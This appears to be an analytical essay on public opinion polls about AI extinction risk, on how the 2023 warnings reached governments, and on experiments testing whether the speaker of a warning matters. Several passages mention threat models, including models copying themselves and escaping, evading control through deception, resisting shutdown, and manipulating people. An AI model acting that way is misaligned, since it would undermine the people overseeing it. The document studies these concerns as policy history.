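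The next two years also fit poorly with the idea that concern simply follows what AI can do. Systems kept improving, yet concern had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website that reported the poll. It was back at 43% in June 2025. Each of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of roughly four points, so the fall and the recovery are probably both real, though not much larger than sampling error could produce. People may have got used to chatbots that had alarmed them at first. As concern recovered, the share who expected AI to harm society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). In Monmouth's polls, by contrast, fear of extinction had grown without a broader rise in dislike of AI.

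Two American polls, Monmouth's in January 2023 and YouGov's in April, after the pause letter, don't show that worry fell from 55% to 46%, because they used different methods. Monmouth telephoned a random sample and asked about a "threat", while YouGov asked members of an online panel about the end of the human race. The age patterns were also opposite. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's poll, the figures were 30% for people aged 65 and over and 60% for those under 30. Opinion can't have reversed like this in ten weeks, so the difference must come largely from the methods.

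YouGov also found a link between experience with AI and concern, which Monmouth's figures don't show. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. This pattern is consistent with people becoming worried by seeing for themselves what the systems can do. But young people probably use these tools more, and in YouGov's polls they are more worried about extinction from almost any cause except war, so age may explain much of the link.

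The level of concern in any of these polls is less reliable than the changes between them. In its second April poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% were concerned. A few questions later, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, although anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending at all. Estimates of probability are just as unreliable. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. It also pointed out that YouGov gives people a list of causes, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, lets them write in their own.

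YouGov does not seem to have published the original American question since June 2025, and the later polls are not substitutes for it. YouGov has since asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. In a poll that ended on 2 April 2026, 47% of Americans ticked "concerned" in a list of feelings about advances in AI (YouGov, 2026). This looks like a continuation of the 46%, but the concern might be about jobs or schoolwork. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, a much milder statement than extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely.

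In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans the British question. Only 16% chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, almost the same as in Britain two years before, while 55% chose nuclear war. Two months earlier, 43% of Americans had said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The August question limited respondents to three causes, whereas people asked about their concerns can express concern about every danger on a list, as one American in ten did in April 2023.

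## Why did the warnings of 2023 reach governments when earlier ones had not?

Governments had heard the warning that people could lose control of AI years before ChatGPT. The White House considered it in 2016 and a House of Lords committee in 2018, but both set it aside, largely because machines with general intelligence seemed a long way off. In October 2023 the British prime minister repeated the warning in a speech as a reason to act, and announced a public body to test the most powerful systems.

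### What governments said before ChatGPT

In 2016 the Obama administration held public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control. It also asked for written comments and received 161. That October it published its conclusions in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years.

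MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the passage on loss of control. The officials accurately described the fear, including that AI could leave people "extinct at worst", and noted that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. They concluded that it "should have little impact on current policy", partly because industry experts expected general AI to be at least decades away. They also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fear was justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research.

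The second reason depends on the first, because the policy was sound only if the forecast was right. Fixing today's problems and funding research is a sensible way to prepare for general AI if it is decades away. But if it may be only a few years away, a government might also want to test or restrict the most powerful systems, which it would be unlikely to do to protect privacy.

That forecast came largely from the field itself. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, though it also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. A computing society's AI group wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never happen, and complained that the media relied on "celebrity non-experts". The US Chamber of Commerce called fears of rogue AI a misunderstanding. By contrast, Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed research that the government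 could fund immediately, including work on systems that don't resist interruption. The Future of Life Institute said that many speakers at the first two workshops wanted to concentrate on short-term concerns.

Musk's warning had reached President Obama, who told Wired that he and his colleagues had all spoken to people like Musk who worried about superintelligent machines. Obama thought it wise to watch for signs of general intelligence, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming and work out what to do. Musk was famous and had access to the president, but Obama still concluded that there was plenty of time.

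The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also heard from people who worried about loss of control. It received 223 written submissions, including one from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and elsewhere (Beard, in *Lords AI Committee Written Evidence*), and visited academics in Cambridge who studied AI's long-term risks. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), mentions superintelligent machines but calls the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It says there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The committee thought AI-specific laws were inappropriate at that stage, but it wanted the government to help convene a global summit on norms for AI. Britain held an AI summit at Bletchley Park five years later.

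Diplomats were discussing control too, but they were mainly concerned with whether a human decides to use force, an issue that arises even if a weapon does what its owner wants. States had been meeting in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, to consider weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are still a useful comparison, because they show that AI researchers could get a subject discussed but couldn't make governments give up something they valued. The request was clear and came from credible people, with over a thousand AI and robotics researchers signing the July 2015 letter asking for a ban. By the end of 2022 the states had agreed on some guiding principles but no treaty, because the forum works by consensus and several military powers didn't want a ban.

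Britain was the first of these governments to treat loss of control as a policy problem. In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning highly capable systems whose goals don't match what people want. The government promised to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments, and to work with national security officials and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic ones. Another passage, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, says that general AI may sound like science fiction, but that concern about it is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field".

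Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, welcomed the attention to longer-term challenges. Their field had evidently made some progress without the publicity generated by a chatbot or a Turing Award winner's resignation. But neither of the two promises on long-term and catastrophic risk had a deadline, and the government's "first focus" was still on existing systems.

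### The pause letter and its signatories

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter is dated eight days later. In its January 2015 letter on research priorities, the institute had made no requests of governments. In the pause letter, it asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said governments should impose a moratorium if laboratories would not quickly agree to pause.

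The clearest official response to the pause letter came from the European Parliament. On 17 April a dozen of its members, most of them working on the EU's AI Act, published an open letter in reply. They found parts of the pause letter needlessly alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention, and they asked the American and European presidents to call a global summit. The pause letter therefore prompted some politicians to respond, though they were already writing a law on AI.

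Two other official actions in those weeks were not responses to the letter. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, just after the letter made the news, because of concerns about personal data and the protection of children. In the same week, the British government published a white paper proposing to leave AI to existing regulators, but its officials must have written nearly all of it before they saw the letter.

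The White House did not seem alarmed at first. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky thought the pause letter was too weak and predicted that everyone on Earth would die. People in the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre replied that the government already had a process for dealing with AI's risks.

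The letter's authority came from its signatories, many of whom disagreed with parts of it. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome described in parts of the letter, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

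The people who signed the letter did so because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, saw the letter as the only way to get the attention it got. Baeza-Yates expected it to have an effect because prominent people had signed it. The signatories' own worries were often about disinformation, fraud, jobs, or companies releasing products that nobody fully understood, but Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), raised Wiener's old problem of a badly chosen objective.

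Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it has not been peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and signatories who disagreed with the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who agreed with every word. The paper therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 50,000 eventual signatories feared extinction. But it does show that it was a mistake to read the list as a thousand experts predicting catastrophe. If the names persuaded politicians, it was partly because they suggested more agreement than existed.

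Several interviewees also described the letter as a response to the race between Microsoft and Google after ChatGPT, and to models whose makers couldn't explain them. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, argued that software developers normally correct mistakes as they go, but that people might get only one chance with this technology. Like most of the others, he was reacting mainly to how fast companies were releasing new systems.

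### A resignation, a Senate hearing and one sentence

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter. Two days later he told a conference at MIT that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from novels and Machiavelli, and that he was "not sure there is a solution", as quoted in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

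The vice-president met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House on 4 May, three days after the news of Hinton's resignation. Nothing the officials said indicates that his resignation prompted the meeting, which would also have been hard to arrange in three days. The resignation certainly changed whom journalists quoted, but its direct effect on governments is much harder to show.

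The Senate hearing of 16 May is better evidence, because the senators gave their reasons. Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a computer-generated clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Neither the demonstration nor the regret about social media depended on who was warning about AI. AI systems had become capable enough to make the demonstration possible, and the regret was years old.

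Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the main witness. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world. He also proposed licences for the most capable models, with tests for whether a model could copy itself and escape.

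Altman had published that sentence in February 2015, when he ran a firm that invested in start-ups. It was as blunt as anything in the 2023 warnings, but it had no visible effect on policy then. In 2023 he ran the company that had made ChatGPT, and a senator read the sentence back to him in Congress. ChatGPT had made him someone whose opinion a senator wanted, and made that opinion sound less far-fetched.

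The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose funders include supporters of effective altruism, published it to make it easier for experts to say openly that they took the most severe risks seriously. More than 350 scientists and executives signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Someone could sign the pause letter for the publicity while objecting to most of it. That was harder with one sentence about extinction, so these signatures are better evidence of what the signatories believed.

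Jean-Pierre answered a question about the statement soberly, saying that the country had to reduce AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Two months earlier, people in the same room had laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die. The statement came from different people and also made a weaker claim, that extinction was a risk worth reducing. Both questions came after GPT-4, so a new model can't explain the change in tone.

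### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

On 24 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives signed the extinction statement six days later, so the statement did not introduce Sunak to the idea of existential risk from AI, though its signatories may well have helped to do so in private.

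Sunak responded to the statement at once. He shared it on Twitter, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure people worried by reports of an existential risk. The statement clearly prompted these remarks, but reassurance was a small response from a prime minister. In the New Statesman the next day, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as still "keenly light touch".

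On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Downing Street announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. The statement may have prompted the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Sunak had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in May and had planned to raise it with President Biden in June. On 24 April, before Hinton's resignation was public, the government had also announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. At that point the taskforce was meant to help Britain build and use such models as well as make them safe.

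Sunak was also reluctant to endorse the fear himself. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that when an interviewer at London Tech Week in June asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he began with jobs and misuse. He then mentioned systems that can do things their makers hadn't foreseen, which led some people to talk of risks that "some would call existential". Hassabis, who had signed the statement and was now advising the government, was speaking alongside him.

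By the autumn Sunak was willing to be more direct. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed weapons, terrorism and fraud, and then said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely. He read out the extinction statement, told his audience not to lose sleep over such an outcome, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to take these risks seriously because so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of them.

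Sunak's speech is the best evidence that a government cared who was giving the warnings in 2023. Of all the people who were worried, he cited the companies that built the systems, rather than anything an AI system had done. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all".

Sunak's stated reason may not have been his only one, or even his main one. Much of the speech was an appeal for investment, in which he boasted about Britain's taxes, visas and new supercomputer. He wanted Britain to lead the world on AI, and safety may have given it an area to lead in. He also chose the least demanding kind of action. He said he would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The White House could have agreed with that in 2016. The new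 institute went further than anything the White House had proposed then, but it did not require companies to stop doing anything.

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, recalled Turing's codebreaking and promised people "peace of mind". The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It said that one source of danger is problems of control, when a system doesn't do what people intend. Officials who mentioned loss of control in 2016 and 2018 had done so to set it aside, but their successors at Bletchley put it on a list of things to work on.

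Some of the summit's critics also thought the warnings had influenced it. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, complained that talk of superintelligence had begun to shape policy. It noted that the summit centred on safety rather than democracy, privacy or jobs. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said that Britain had abandoned its sensible approach from earlier in the year for "an expedient but misguided path" (Woollacott, in *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*). These critics had no reason to flatter the people who gave the warnings, so their complaints are some evidence that the warnings had an effect, though opponents can overestimate each other's influence too.

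American officials gave a different account of their motives. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The dangers listed in the order include models that evade human control through deception. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard how well a machine could clone a voice, and watched a new Mission: Impossible film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed's account was brief and partly a joke, but all his examples except the film were things machines could visibly do. His account fits the timing explanation better than Sunak's speech does.

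### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The people warning about AI in 2023 differed from those who had done so in 2015. Two of the three pioneers of deep learning now called extinction a serious risk, and the heads of the leading companies agreed with them. Hinton had also left his job, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising his employer's products. The explanation that governments listened because of who was speaking depends heavily on these differences, so their causes matter.

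Hinton said he had changed his mind because of what the systems could do. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In May 2023 he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His remarks to The New Yorker in 2015 show that he already doubted whether people could control such machines, so he had mainly changed his estimate of when they would arrive.

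Hinton also had a technical reason, which he explained to MIT Technology Review. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person. He concluded that the method used to train such models might be a better way of learning than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a digital model can also train on different material and then combine the results, so that each copy gains what the others learned.

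One objection to the comparison with the brain is that a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so its knowledge may reflect the amount of text rather than how well it learns. Hinton replied that people also learn slowly at first, over years of childhood. He thought it fairer to compare how people and trained models learn a new task, which a trained model can often do from a few examples. His argument about copies doesn't depend on this comparison, because sharing knowledge would be an advantage even if each copy learned less efficiently than a person.

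Hinton changed his mind because of new capabilities, some of which the public couldn't yet try. He was impressed, for example, by PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. Google had not released it to the public when he first saw it do so. He had also been trying to design computers that work more like brains, and came to think that digital computers had the advantage.

Bengio's account is more closely tied to ChatGPT. He had known the argument about loss of control for years, as Krueger also recalls, but had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In interviews and an essay that August, he described spending the first weeks after ChatGPT's release looking for its weaknesses, as a researcher would. Over the winter he realised how much it could do and how little time might be left. In July he told the Senate, at the hearing where Russell also testified,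 that human-level AI might now be years or decades away.

Bengio also wrote that it is hard to accept that your life's work might do great harm, and he thought this had kept him from facing the argument earlier. Krueger had said much the same about the whole field. If they are right, researchers needed more than a good argument to change their minds, and a machine that could hold a conversation was difficult to ignore.

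Both men worried about more than loss of control. When the extinction statement came out, Bengio told the Associated Press that his main concerns were people using AI to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and attack computers. Officials who listened to him heard at least as much about misuse as about loss of control.

### Could events have done it without them?

If new capabilities changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds, then their warnings were partly a result of the new systems. An analyst who counts the effect of the warnings separately from the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4 will give the two men too much credit, because they wouldn't have issued the warnings without those systems. Their own explanations and the dates support this. Neither man was giving the blunt warning in public before ChatGPT was released, and both were within six months of its release.

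The argument works less well for everyone else. LeCun had the same expertise and saw the same systems, but he was not persuaded. He thought language models lacked basic abilities such as planning, and that people were a long way from building anything they would need to fear. So the new capabilities made it easier to change sides but didn't force anyone to. Some of the company heads had no need to change sides, because they had worried about superintelligence long before ChatGPT brought them an audience. Altman's sentence dates from 2015, and Shane Legg had helped found DeepMind with such dangers in mind.

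The speakers themselves may still have made a difference. GPT-4 remained the most powerful model available to the public from mid-March to late May 2023. Yet between late March and late May, the British government went from publishing a white paper about existing regulators to discussing existential threats in Downing Street, and people in the White House press room stopped laughing at the subject. No comparable advance in the technology explains either change, but Hinton, the company executives and hundreds of other signatories had spoken out in the meantime.

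Some of this may, however, have been a delayed reaction to GPT-4, since officials needed time to try it, read about it and brief ministers. British, French and American officials had also begun consulting Russell between January and March, before any of the new warnings. Some official interest would probably have developed that spring even without an open letter. Polls of the public are too far apart to settle the matter.

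The speakers' influence is clearer in governments' choice of which danger to worry about. Someone who tries ChatGPT learns that a machine can write essays, make things up and help a fraudster, but not that a more capable machine might resist being switched off. Italy reacted to ChatGPT as a threat to personal data, schools reacted to it as a way to cheat, and Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was unemployment. Officials needed somebody to explain the argument that such systems could lead to loss of control. Russell had been explaining it for a decade, so the explanation didn't have to come from Hinton. But Sunak gave the developers' warnings as his reason and did not mention Russell.

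Another reason was that fewer experts were offering reassurance. In 2016 officials in Washington asked whether they should worry about superintelligence, and the field's associations told them that most researchers were sceptical. In 2018 the Lords relied on a computer scientist for their view that general AI had made almost no progress. In May 2023 two of the three pioneers of deep learning were saying that the danger was serious, and only LeCun was saying that it was not. ChatGPT had helped to produce this split.

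## Do people respond differently according to who gives the warning?

Sunak gave the developers' own warnings as his reason for acting, but the public may judge speakers differently than he did. An experiment could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names, but nobody seems to have published one on loss of control. The closest tests suggest that people respond more to what they are told, and perhaps to where they read or see it, than to who is speaking.

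Speakers differ in ways that could affect how people respond to their warnings. Hinton had expertise and, after leaving Google, some independence from the industry. Hawking had fame without expertise in AI. Altman knew what his company was building and stood to profit from it. Speakers may also have a university post or a controversial funder, and people may or may not trust the outlets that carry their warnings.

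### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the Existential Risk Observatory tested how people reacted to news articles and videos about AI and extinction. According to its *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people took part, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Before and after reading or watching an item, participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% moved AI up their list or added it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

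One reader of the results suggested that a CNN video had done especially well because it featured Hawking. Another reader pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than other items. Hawking's fame may have helped the video, but the results can be explained without it.

The second test, in April 2023, used seven items, with 50 Americans for each. The Existential Risk Observatory added a question about concern, answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

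| Item | People who moved AI up their list or added it | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction from AI | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
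| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are probably more persuasive. The groups were small, though. For a difference between 48% and 30% in two groups of 50, the margin of error is:

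1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 19 points

The gap between Yudkowsky's article and either Fox item could therefore barely be due to chance. The two Fox groups combined were 19 points below the top four, with a margin of error of about 11, so Fox probably did worse. But every outlet carried a different item, and the Observatory found that longer articles and videos tended to do better. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members lean liberal, and a more conservative sample might have trusted Fox more and CNN less.

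The two Time articles allow a better comparison of authors because they share an outlet. Yudkowsky, who wrote one, has no academic post. The other was by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Barten, who runs the Observatory. Both articles raised concern by the same amount, and Yudkowsky's raised the estimated chance of extinction more than any other item. With 50 readers, one person who goes from 10% to 100% adds 1.8 percentage points to the average, so his lead may mean little. But his article did about as well as several items featuring a professor or a celebrity, so an academic title was evidently not necessary to persuade readers.

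Neither test had a control group that read an unrelated article and then answered the questions again, so some people may have changed their answers only because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The size of the effects is therefore unreliable. Comparisons between items are less affected, since every group was under much the same pressure to give the expected answers.

The Observatory also compared the answers people gave before it showed them anything. The share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory called this 178% growth, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the increase is 78%, or 5.4 percentage points. It suggested that coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise, and at least 80% of each April group had heard of the chatbot. The pause letter and GPT-4 also came out between the two dates.

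Later surveys make it harder to credit eminent speakers with the increase. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all fell between April 2023 and April 2024, yet the share rose by only about 3 points that year, a change that could be chance in surveys of about 300 people. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. Even so, if those warnings had greatly affected the public, the April 2024 survey should have shown it, unless the effect had already faded.

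### A talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

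The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have been responding to an argument that was new to them, in which case another speaker could have had the same effect.

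That is only a guess, because there was no other speaker to compare Soares with and no comparison group that hadn't heard a talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. He was also not quite an outsider that evening, since Harvard's science division co-hosted the event and the university's name may have lent him authority.

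### Experiments that vary the source

One experiment came close to testing whether AI experts respond differently when a warning comes from Russell. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and gave each of them one of four short texts at random. One was from Russell's 2014 essay on myths and moonshine. The others were an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

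The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't change their beliefs significantly more than the others did, including the WIRED article. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a very large effect. The texts also made different arguments, so even if Russell's had clearly changed beliefs the most, the experiment couldn't have shown whether this was because he was a professor or because of his reasoning.

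Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the old argument about the off switch, or had only heard the name. A good machine-learning researcher may know little about the case for or against loss of control, and a newspaper reader has no easy way to tell.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effect of the speaker separately from that of the message, though their subject was AI's effect on the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts, which were either positive or negative about AI and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5.

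| Message | Change when a scientist was the source | Change when a news outlet was the source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that changing the source of a message moved the average by at most 2 points, while changing the message itself moved it by about 50. The source made a detectable difference to only one of the outcomes they measured, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which neither the messenger's knowledge nor their trustworthiness mattered.

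The result may not carry over to warnings about extinction. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority. People also have some idea of why using a lot of electricity might be bad. They may have less to go on when judging a claim as strange as losing control of AI, and so depend more on who is making it.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design closer to what is needed. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each saw a mock social-media post about a risk from AI. The source was a scientist, a government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet, a popular science commentator or an AI, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Zhang has released the raw data without the results. Each combination of source and risk type had only about 53 people, so modest differences between sources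 will be hard to detect.

Polls about the pause letter offer a similar comparison. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause barely changed support for one. That month, Rethink Priorities told 2,444 Americans that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and estimated support at 51%, somewhat lower than YouGov's figures. The disagreement among leaders may have reduced support, but the two polls differed in other ways, and support did not fall in a version of YouGov's question that also mentioned opposition.

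The danger a warning describes seems to matter more than who gives it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Each theme had only three messages, and the lead author works for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public. But if people find extinction the least compelling reason to worry about AI, even a more persuasive speaker would find it hard to convince them.

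*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study of 1,200 Americans by a master's student at Oxford, found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to making people see a greater risk. The study varied the emotional tone of the message but not the speaker. A trusted speaker might well make a message more credible, but nobody has tested this properly.

### Whom people say they trust

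In surveys, people say they trust some sources more than others. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Respondents preferred that scientific organisations and national regulators, rather than the companies, decide whether and how to develop advanced AI.

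AI companies are at a disadvantage when they give warnings because many people distrust them. In the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues cover, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. A warning from an executive can also sound like advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes the former technology executive Steve Dowling, who called such warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way for companies to justify their existence. Axios acknowledged that the executives might be honest. Still, their signatures on the extinction statement probably carried more weight with Sunak than with the public.

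*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel to compare how Americans saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they doubted the scientists' prudence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which took part in the research, connects this with unease about unintended consequences. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless might readily believe one who admits to being reckless, or might stop listening to all of them.

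These polls are too recent to show whom people trusted in 2015. But Russell was a university researcher throughout, the kind of source Americans now say they trust, and his warnings still got little public attention before ChatGPT.

People might also respond best to speakers who resemble them, but a lack of resemblance is an unlikely reason for public indifference. Kate Crawford observed in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. If that put women off, they should have been harder to persuade, but they changed their estimates more than men did in the Observatory's first test. In the Rethink Priorities poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. These results don't prove that resemblance is irrelevant, because women may worry more about new technology whoever is warning about it.

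### Effective altruism

Funders close to effective altruism helped pay for Russell's centre, the Future of Life Institute's research grants and the Center for AI Safety, so the publishers of both the pause letter and the extinction statement had links to the movement. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the public dismissed the warnings as the cause of a small, rather odd group of philanthropists.

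Hardly anyone in the general public knew enough about effective altruism to respond differently to a warning because it came from effective altruists. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About 19% said they had heard of effective altruism. After checking what people understood by the term, Rethink Priorities estimated the true figure at 6.7% on a lenient standard and 2.6% on a strict one. YouGov later reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* argues that this is far too high, because many people claim to know a term they have never encountered.

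The same thing happened in a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 Americans in early 2025. In it, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They estimated that 1–2% really knew of effective altruism by a lenient standard. Bostrom was no better known than a person they had invented. Rethink Priorities is close to the movement but has no obvious reason to make it look obscure.

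Among people who had heard of the movement, 65% to 70% viewed it positively in 2025 and 20% to 28% viewed it negatively. When the researchers described the movement to people who had not heard of it, and mentioned that it supports work on risks from AI, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively.

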